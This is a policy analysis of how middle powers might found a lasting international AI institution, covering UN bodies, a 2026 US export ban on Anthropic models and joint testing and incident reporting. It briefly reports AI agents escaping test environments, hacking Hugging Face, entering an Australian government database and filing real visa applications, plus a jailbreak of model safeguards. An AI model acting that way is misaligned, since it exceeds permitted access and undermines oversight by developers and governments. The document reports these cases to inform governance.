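# How middle powers could found a lasting international AI institution: interests, capacity and candidate members

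## What middle powers are and which international AI bodies exist

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other governments buy and regulate these systems, and a few supply essential parts for them, but they have little say over what the developers make or when they release it. Some of these governments, usually called middle powers, have begun to ask whether they could found an international AI institution without waiting for the United States or China. The answer depends partly on what resources these states have and partly on what existing international bodies do.

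### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI alone. The term is much older than AI, and scholars have never agreed on its definition. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) sets out two rival definitions. The first is based on material weight. The second is based on conduct, and holds that middle powers can champion international law and multilateral institutions because they are relatively safe from the contest between the great powers. The standard example is Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister during the Suez Crisis of 1956, who designed the first United Nations peacekeeping force so that Britain and France could leave a war they had started. Canada could not have forced either country out of Egypt, but Pearson had a plan they could accept.

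Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, adapts the term to AI in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). It defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. This definition excludes the two leaders but sets no real minimum for other countries, since almost any ambitious government has that aim. A minimum matters more than an upper limit when choosing founding members, because each has to contribute something the group would otherwise lack.

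*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory of technically capable middle powers, which it calls "technological swing states". It argues that because AI systems are opaque, the United States and China cannot credibly check each other's capabilities or promises. Authority would then shift to whoever audits and certifies the systems, and a capable third country could do that. The argument is theoretical and works only if the two great powers want promises from each other.

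### What frontier AI depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running enormous amounts of text, images and code through specialised chips, and then need more chips to serve users. The computing power used for both is called compute.

AI depends on a long supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses these machines to produce chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Memory makers, led by South Korean firms, supply fast "high-bandwidth" memory. Cloud companies install the finished hardware in data centres, which need a large and steady supply of electricity. Developers train models there, and other businesses build applications on those models.

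Some of these stages are chokepoints, controlled by a few suppliers that cannot be replaced quickly. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several stages, including those dominated by ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. In high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and paid access to models, the top three suppliers together hold over 60%. ASML and TSMC are based outside both the United States and China, but their hosts have less freedom than this suggests. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

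### Why AI-capable states are a different group

An AI-capable state is one that has something advanced AI depends on, such as chips, chip-making equipment, compute, skilled researchers, capital or a strong testing institute. This definition includes many middle powers but excludes many others.

South Korea belongs to both groups. It has the memory chip industry, and its science ministry, cited by Brookings, counts eight notable Korean AI models in 2025. The United Nations panel found only 13 that year from all countries outside the United States and China. The two counts may rest on the same list, since their American and Chinese totals match. If so, South Korea built more than half of the 13.

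Brazil is a middle power on any traditional measure. It belongs to the G20, and its national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. But *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a count by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, that found no AI computing hubs in South America. Brazil would bring diplomatic reach and a large market to a founding group, but it controls no chokepoint in the AI supply chain.

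Taiwan, by contrast, has the world's most advanced chip factories, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and it has no seat at the UN. When the United States gathered signatures for Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains, Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate statement. Its status would cause the same difficulty with a founding treaty.

Chatham House mentions other assets, including cheap energy in the Gulf states and the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland, which lower the power needs of data centres. It also counts regulatory leadership as a source of standing. Brookings describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management". That goes a little too far, because the European Union's market rules have changed how large American companies behave, but such rules do not give a government the means to build or run a model.

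### The size of the gap

American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Brookings quotes. China's reported total was $12.4 billion, which understates China's strength because it leaves out much state-directed money.

Company spending on buildings and equipment is larger still. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, uses the companies' own guidance to put the 2026 total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Not all of this is for AI, and some of it pays for sites abroad. By comparison, the European Union plans to build up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. It offers up to €10 billion of public money for them and hopes to attract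 at least €20 billion more from investors. The four American companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the entire European programme in about fifteen days.

According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was everywhere else. These shares are by location, and they overstate how much compute the rest of the world controls. Camelli and de Mooij report ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so these companies often control the data centres located in middle powers.

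No coalition of middle powers could match these sums, as Brookings acknowledges while arguing for a joint effort. An institution that tried to outspend the leaders would fail, but testing models, setting common terms or pooling a few scarce assets would cost much less.

### Four kinds of international body

The loosest kind of international body is a forum, where governments meet, talk and perhaps issue a declaration. Examples include the G7, the G20 and the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. A network of agencies goes further, because its members compare methods and share results. AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have such a network.

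A treaty organisation is based on a binding agreement between states and has its own legal personality, budget and staff. The World Health Organization is one, and China is setting up another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 states signed in July 2026. In a jointly owned enterprise, governments or their national companies hold shares in a business that produces something. Urenco, which enriches uranium, grew out of a 1970 treaty between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Customers pay Urenco for its product, so it does not depend on annual grants from ministries.

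These kinds of institution overlap. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, also lists small secretariats that only support a treaty, such as the unit that serves the Biological Weapons Convention. A binding treaty does not by itself create an organisation with much capacity.

Whether a body lasts depends on four things. The first is a legal basis, which means a government that loses interest has to withdraw formally rather than just stop attending. The second is assessed funding, where each member owes a share fixed by formula, so the budget does not depend on what members choose to give each year. The third is permanent staff, who preserve methods and contacts when ministers change. The fourth is a service that members would miss if the body closed, which no treaty clause can guarantee.

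The Global Partnership on AI is a cautionary case. In 2018 France and Canada proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate science panel. Governments instead launched the Partnership in 2020 as a voluntary grouping. Four years later it merged into the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies.

There is a reasonable argument against founding a new institution. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analysed 327 policy documents from the G20, the African Union and two Asian and Pacific groupings, ASEAN and APEC. It found that all four forums share the same ten priorities but pursue them with different tools, and concluded that what rules do matters more than what form they take. If that is right, governments can cooperate through the forums they already have. But the documents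 record intentions, so they can't show whether the policies worked, and none of the four forums tests frontier models.

### What the United Nations already has

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus. Their founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military matters.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs, and these must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no power to inspect a company, demand data or set a standard. The UN General Assembly voted 117 to two in February 2026 to appoint the first members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General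 Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist, chair the Panel.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual forum of up to two days, open to every UN member. It does not negotiate treaties. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

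The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the version in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw convergence on four points: AI's promise has to be weighed against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment; human rights, and children's safety above all, matter at every stage; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Hardly anyone would object to these points, but their weakness is that they commit nobody to anything.

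The session also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator above states. Costa Rica suggested shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports as a first target for 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but concedes that it cannot bind the United States or China.

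*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other participants put safety first. The United States and China also disagreed about the UN process. China backed it, while the United States took part only at working level. In September 2025, a senior White House official had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes that speech as a sharp break with earlier American policy.

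Both UN bodies do poorly on durability. They rest on a resolution that a new Secretary-General cannot cancel but the Assembly can let lapse, and the Assembly may decide their future in the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution asks the Secretariat to support them "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and one private foundation paid for or assisted the Panel's first report, and staff on loan from other UN bodies helped to draft it. Middle powers therefore already bear part of the cost of the world's main scientific assessment of AI, but no rule obliges them to continue.

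The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists for 3–4 May 2027 in New York. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair it. The resolution requires them, unlike their predecessors, to hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the process comes to negotiation.

### What no existing body does

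The Institute for Law & AI sorts proposals for new institutions by seven functions. The same list can be used to check which functions existing bodies perform.

| Function | Who does it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN Panel | Power to obtain data from developers |
| Political agreement | UN Dialogue, G7, G20, OECD | Binding commitments |
| Coordination of rules | Standards bodies, OECD, regional groupings | Common risk categories and incident reports |
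| Enforcement | National regulators and the EU, each within its own market | Any international enforcer |
| Emergency response | Public databases log incidents after the event | A shared crisis protocol and a team to run it |
| Joint research | National and regional programmes | A shared laboratory working at the frontier |
| Sharing access and benefits | Scattered capacity-building schemes | A standing fund with secure money |

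Independent testing is relevant to several of these rows, and the lack of it is probably the most serious gap. Leading developers set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and the United Nations panel notes that no standard evaluation or outside check supports those thresholds. Government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the specialists to assess a frontier model themselves. A few national institutes do test such models, but each answers to its own government and depends on developers for access. Camelli and de Mooij find no global mechanism for assessing risks that cross borders. The Kenyan or Portuguese government, for example, has no international body to ask whether a new model is safe to connect to its power grid.

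## Why middle powers might want an institution of their own

Governments that talk about founding an AI institution want four things: secure access to frontier models, protection from accidents and misuse that begin abroad, a share of the economic gains, and a say in the rules. Politicians tend to call all four "sovereignty", but a body that serves one interest may do nothing for another. A testing institute could tell the Portuguese government whether a model is safe for its power grid, but it couldn't stop the US government from withdrawing that model.

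### The June 2026 access cut-off

In June 2026, Washington withdrew Mythos and Fable 5, two models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Anthropic had recently extended Mythos, its most powerful model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a paper by three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The company had also just released Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards meant to keep users away from the underlying model's hacking abilities.

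On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which let a government block foreign access to sensitive technology, to order Anthropic to bar every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-American staff (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials told the company they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and would probably also work on rival models that anyone could still use.

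The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its less powerful models stayed available.

DW notes that earlier American controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Allies could hardly have predicted it. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the White House had only recently issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licences for AI models.

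Allied politicians reacted within days. According to The Edge Singapore, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed how over-reliance on certain models leaves countries vulnerable. Earlier in the year he had proposed that Canada, Britain and European states share computing resources with Japan and South Korea. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported other responses. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain through a consortium.

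The anger crossed party lines. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists calls for AI sovereignty from the French centrist Gabriel Attal and from Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders on the far right. Support that broad could survive a change of government, although a nationalist who wants a French or Dutch model may not want a joint one.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept Fable 5 restricted, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune. The administration also temporarily held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

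Many Europeans called this a "kill switch". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagrees. It sees the episode as a contested safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, which affected foreigners as a by-product. This is probably fair about the motive, since American users lost the models too. But British hospitals still suddenly lost Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. Washington also has reason not to repeat the order, since it undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad, as a Brookings commentary points out.

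An international institution could not have overruled the Commerce Department, but it might have tested the jailbreak and published a finding, or kept a weaker shared model running as a fallback. Either step would have helped without guaranteeing access.

### Accidents and attacks that begin abroad

AI can also harm a country that never chose to use it. Two incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and can operate other software. The UN's scientific panel described how a group of agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Both accounts appear in the Center on International Cooperation's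 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The two incidents show that an agent built by a company in one country can get into another government's records, though two are too few to show how often this will happen. The affected government will often know little beyond what the company tells it.

On the day of the Australian disclosure, France convened the UN Security Council's first session devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The United States and China have a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, but it gives a country like Australia no rights. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. For example, a government that tells its partners about a dangerous flaw still has the information, and may get the next warning from one of them.

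### A share of the gains and a say in the rules

The economic interest is harder to assess, because analysts disagree about where the money will go. Forethought, a research group, is fairly optimistic. It argues that AI creates value when people combine it with other inputs, such as factories and skilled staff, and that most of these inputs are outside the United States. Most of the added value should therefore arise there too, and much of the surplus should go to foreign users if they keep their access to AI. In *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Anton Leicht and Dean Ball instead expect AI to move income from workers to owners of capital, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it.

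Much of this disagreement depends on prices. A German manufacturer might double its output with an American model but keep little of the gain if only one company sells a model that good and charges a high price for it. With several competing suppliers, the manufacturer would keep more. Middle powers could improve their terms by buying together. EU public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year on works, goods and services, according to Brookings, although only a small part of that could go to AI.

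Many states now want a say in the rules for AI. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The American position had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". States that want binding rules soon may therefore have to begin without the United States, and accept that their rules will at first bind only themselves and companies in their markets.

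### When an institution would be worth most

How much these interests matter depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and co-authors describe four scenarios, based on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems outperform open-source and low-cost ones. They call the scenarios Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

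In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of compute produce fast progress, and the gap between the leading companies and their rivals is large. The leaders learn to prevent "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls away from China, which gives it both the means and the motive to ration its best systems. Allied agencies might get some access, but the public would get much less.

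The table below uses the same two variables to estimate what an institution would be worth. These estimates are inferences and are not part of Carnegie's matrix.

| | Cheap systems are close to the best | The best systems are far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Low: a state can switch suppliers and has time to adapt alone | Moderate: access matters, and there is time to negotiate it jointly |
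| **Fast progress** | High for safety: dangerous abilities soon reach anyone who can download a model | Highest for access, if the institution already exists |

The condition in the last cell matters because once Chokepoint World arrives, the United States has little reason to bargain with a group that is still drafting its statutes. The Carnegie paper acknowledges that the two variables are linked, since an approach that relies on ever more compute may both speed up progress and widen the gap.

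A large gap would not always lead to restrictions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between military and economic uses of AI. A great power that values its systems mainly as weapons can keep them to itself, but if it wants economic growth from them, it has to spread their use through its own economy and ideally to its allies.

Late 2026 still looks closer to the bottom left of the table than to Chokepoint World. Progress is fast, but Brookings describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as near the frontier and very cheap. For now, that makes the case for an institution rest more on safety than on access.

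### The Vassal's Wager

A state that expects one superpower to win the AI race may want to side with it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The paper assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research. The best system would then improve fastest, and the leading country's advantage would grow until no other country could resist it. The end point would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

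For the bet to succeed, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with a rival that sees defeat coming. An ally that gave each of these a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all three at about one in three. Even then, the ally's sovereignty would depend on the patron's goodwill. It would have no recourse if the patron decided to take its territory or dictate its laws.

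The argument depends heavily on AI progress continuing until AI can automate AI research. If progress stalls before then, the paper concedes, no single factor decides the outcome and the future is harder to predict. Allies would then keep some of the leverage they have today. The June episode fits this milder scenario, since the administration reversed itself within three weeks. But it also showed how little an alliance guarantees, because the order treated British and Canadian citizens the same as everyone else.

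A body that only secures access would be too modest for a state that accepts the premise, and some people who share this view want a treaty that bans building superintelligence. A state that rejects the premise can still ask what its patron has promised in writing.

### The case for a national strategy

Many states may do better without a new institution. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, the Chatham House paper on sovereign AI, sets out four pathways, only one of which involves pooling resources with other middle powers.

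A state that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. To do this, it has to invest heavily, make good guesses about which part will matter in ten years, and keep the asset once it has it. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss.

Alignment means committing to one superpower in return for preferential access. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, offering capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme. Alignment is quick and avoids the cost of building everything at home. But the aligned state has few options if the superpower's priorities change, so Chatham House advises governments to get the terms in writing and keep enough expertise to be able to leave.

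Hedging means mixing suppliers. Japan uses Nvidia chips, American clouds and American frontier models, but funds Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging takes considerable technical skill and can arouse suspicion in both Washington and Beijing.

Sharing is the pathway that leads towards an institution. States that share buy compute together, align their rules and bargain as a group, which makes it harder for a great power to isolate any one of them. Chatham House thinks this works best when members face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline. Small groups, such as the Nordic countries, may therefore find this easier than the EU.

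June 2026 was a rough test of leverage and hedging. The order barred all foreign nationals, so neither ASML's machines nor the Emirates' investment secured an exemption, though such leverage may have helped to shorten the ban. Those that had hedged were probably best placed, because they could move their work to another model. No middle-power institution existed, so we can't tell whether sharing would have worked better.

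There is also a case for adopting AI faster than others. The Foundation for American Innovation paper argues that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, and need not waste effort on a race they were never going to win. It warns against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives", and a treaty organisation that takes five years to open could be one. But the first unsolved problem the paper lists is how to guarantee access to imported AI. A country that rebuilds its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model has more to lose when the supplier's government intervenes.

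Ball and Leicht, who wrote it, have both taken positions that support this. Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the June order "cartoonish". Leicht, in an interview with Tom Reed, argues that allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. Leicht has also proposed tying Europe's industry more closely to American AI companies. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks this proposal, arguing that it would lead to further capture.

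*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar case for adoption but treats cooperation as the way to achieve it. It argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes if people actually use it. It proposes a small, practical partnership between Britain and Canada rather than a grand project. The partnership would include shared procurement and joint testing, and allies in Europe and Asia could join later.

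National strategies work best for the economic interest, because governments can act quickly and tailor policy to their own industries. They can secure access for states with something to trade, such as the Emirates, but work much less well for others. They are weakest on safety and rules. Specialisation would not have kept an American agent out of an Australian database, and few middle powers can influence a developer's testing on their own.

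### What the candidates share and what divides them

Safety is the easiest interest to share. If a joint team finds that a model can attack water systems, Canada can use the finding without making it less useful to Japan. The candidates may still disagree about how much to spend on safety. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the June order by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity.

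Most candidate members don't want Washington or Beijing to set the rules for AI, but they may not agree on what those rules should contain.

Middle powers share a grievance when they are denied access to advanced AI, but offers of access divide them. Anthropic gave fifteen partner countries early use of Mythos, which left most of the world out. A state with a privileged deal has less reason to pay for a collective guarantee of access, and may fear losing its deal if it joins a group that Washington dislikes. That fear has some basis. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed the American-led Pax Silica, and a draft State Department letter described by Brookings would treat signing as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives". The letter was aimed mainly at China's new organisation, but its wording could also cover a body founded by American allies.

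The candidates compete most directly over the economic gains. Only one country can host a given data centre, and a contract that goes to the French developer Mistral is lost to Canada's Cohere. European governments already argue over who will host shared compute, who will pay for it and whose company will lead. Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfer, although their industries are complementary.

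## Choosing what the institution will do

A founding group has to decide what its institution will do before it picks members, because a body that tests AI models needs different member states from one that builds them. Most proposals for middle powers would give such an institution one of three jobs: testing models and reporting incidents, building AI that members share, or restricting the development of superintelligence.

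### Testing models and reporting incidents

The testing job would build on existing work. In November 2024, AI security institutes and similar government offices formed an international network. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain coordinates the network in 2026.

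Members have run three joint exercises. In the 2024 pilot, they tested one model on two software platforms and compared how details of method, such as a limit on the length of answers, affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2025 they tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. That July they tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, as the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains. Britain, Japan and Singapore led both 2025 exercises. The Australian government and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, do not list the United States among the participants in either.

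The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and elicit a model's full capabilities. The members plan to focus on agents next.

These exercises are useful, but they concern methods, and none aimed to tell a government whether it could safely connect a particular model to its hospitals. It is also unclear how much evaluators should share. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed this as unresolved in early 2026. Canada's institute has since argued for being open about aims and methods but withholding test data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks. A joint testing team would have to exchange that sensitive material,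 so it would need vetted staff and secure premises.

A permanent institution could turn the cooperation into a testing service. Members would second specialists to a common team and divide the work, so that one office tested models for hacking ability and another for the ability to help with biological weapons. A developer would submit a model before release. The team would test it, send members a confidential report and publish a short summary. Each member would then decide whether to use or restrict the model, since few governments would hand that decision to an international body at the start.

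Incident reporting first needs a common definition of an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold in the state's mandatory reporting law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as events during training, testing and internal use.

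*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows why the definition should be that wide. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, so a definition based on harm would exclude the episode. Other governments would still want to know that an agent had moved from a test to a live government system.

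Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot on 28 October 2026, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participants would agree on categories of incident and the details to record, look for secure ways to exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether to expand it. Governments, businesses and other users could report failures and near misses, much as airlines do. At present most of the information comes from developers, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies decide how, when and what to report. Finland and Norway promised expert talks but gave no timetable, and they did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

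Through an alert channel, a duty officer would receive incident reports, grade their severity and warn other members within hours. The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it is meant to inform policy, not to send urgent warnings. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and the United States has proposed a notification mechanism to China, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Neither arrangement covers other governments.

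Britain and the EU are the most important members for this job. Britain has led much of the joint testing, and the EU's reporting law already applies to American developers. Japan and Singapore are almost as important because of their role in the testing exercises.

The cost would be modest. If the institution employed 200 specialists at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, and spent the same amount again on computing and secure premises, it would need $120 million a year, or $12 million from each of ten members. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $120 million about every hour and a quarter in the third quarter of 2026. The staffing figures are illustrative, but members could afford even a budget three times as large.

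Access is a much bigger problem than money. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but a serious test may require the model before release, a version without its usual safeguards, enough usage to run thousands of long tasks, and records of the steps an agent took. For a closed model, only the developer can provide these, and it can attach conditions or refuse. Washington can also intervene, and the wording of its June 2026 order shut out foreign government testers too. A new institution might therefore get less access than Britain's institute gets on its own, and Britain might not want to put its arrangements at risk.

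This objection narrows the job but doesn't rule it out. A team can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it without the developer's permission. Since Chinese open-weight models are near the frontier, such tests would cover many of the systems that members' hospitals and companies might run. Incident reports from users don't require the developer's consent either.

For closed American models, the institution would have to make cooperation worthwhile for their developers. It could offer them one test that ten governments accept instead of ten separate tests. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, although the Commission could not simply pass what it learned to outsiders. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* concludes that middle powers have to build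 safety frameworks in close cooperation with Silicon Valley companies.

The companies sound willing to cooperate. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast systems to report and classify incidents, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards and an incident notification system. On 9 November, leading AI companies joined governments in Paris in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). But such a pledge doesn't give testers access to the models. The founders should get written terms of access from at least one leading developer before they announce anything.

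### Building and sharing AI

A testing body could tell members which foreign models to trust, but members would still depend on those models. The most ambitious alternative is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks withdrawn services, data theft and poor terms of trade, while a state that holds back may fall behind economically and militarily.

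Under the blueprint, the partners would pool computing centres, specialist data and the work of preparing that data, and recruit leading researchers with ties to member countries. They would make a few research bets that don't depend on outspending the leaders. They would also aim for reliability, which industries such as health care need before they can use AI widely.

The OECD's *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* explains how countries could split the costs of a shared model. Training is a large cost that developers pay before anyone uses the model, so partners can divide it. The cost of inference, which means running the finished model, grows with use, and each country can pay for its own. Members would therefore train one model together, then adapt and run copies at home. Federated learning could help with the joint training. Each centre trains on its own data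 and sends its partners only the changes to the model, so sensitive records stay in the country.

The blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure makes the case look stronger than it is, because it includes a Canadian who has spent ten years at a laboratory in San Francisco. The blueprint aims to bring such people home, but the institution would have to offer computing power and pay that compete with the laboratory's.

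Brookings proposes a narrower approach, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Members would keep control of the most important layers of their AI systems and accept depending on others for the rest. They would share large training runs, computing infrastructure, testing and some datasets, while companies and governments built their own applications on top. The proposal would concentrate on AI for critical and regulated settings, such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. A regulator may refuse to allow a Chinese controller in a power grid at any price, so a trusted supplier could charge more. Competing on price in ordinary factory automation would be hopeless, since China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024.

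The Brookings plan would pay for this in an unusual way, by having each government commit a fixed share of its purchases in certain categories over a fixed period. Japanese and Korean suppliers could bid in Europe, and European suppliers in Japan and South Korea. A company with a signed contract can borrow against it, build the product and use data from its first customers to improve the next version. World Trade Organization rules on public procurement limit discrimination against outside suppliers, so the governments would have to rely partly on security exceptions, which American and Chinese companies would probably contest.

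A third approach starts with an existing model. Apertus is an open-source language model built in Switzerland. In the Taipei Times, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan describe how public and commercial computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled capacity to offer the model free to users worldwide. A non-profit, the Public AI Inference Utility, provides access through the web, and a user's question might go to a supercomputer in Switzerland or Australia.

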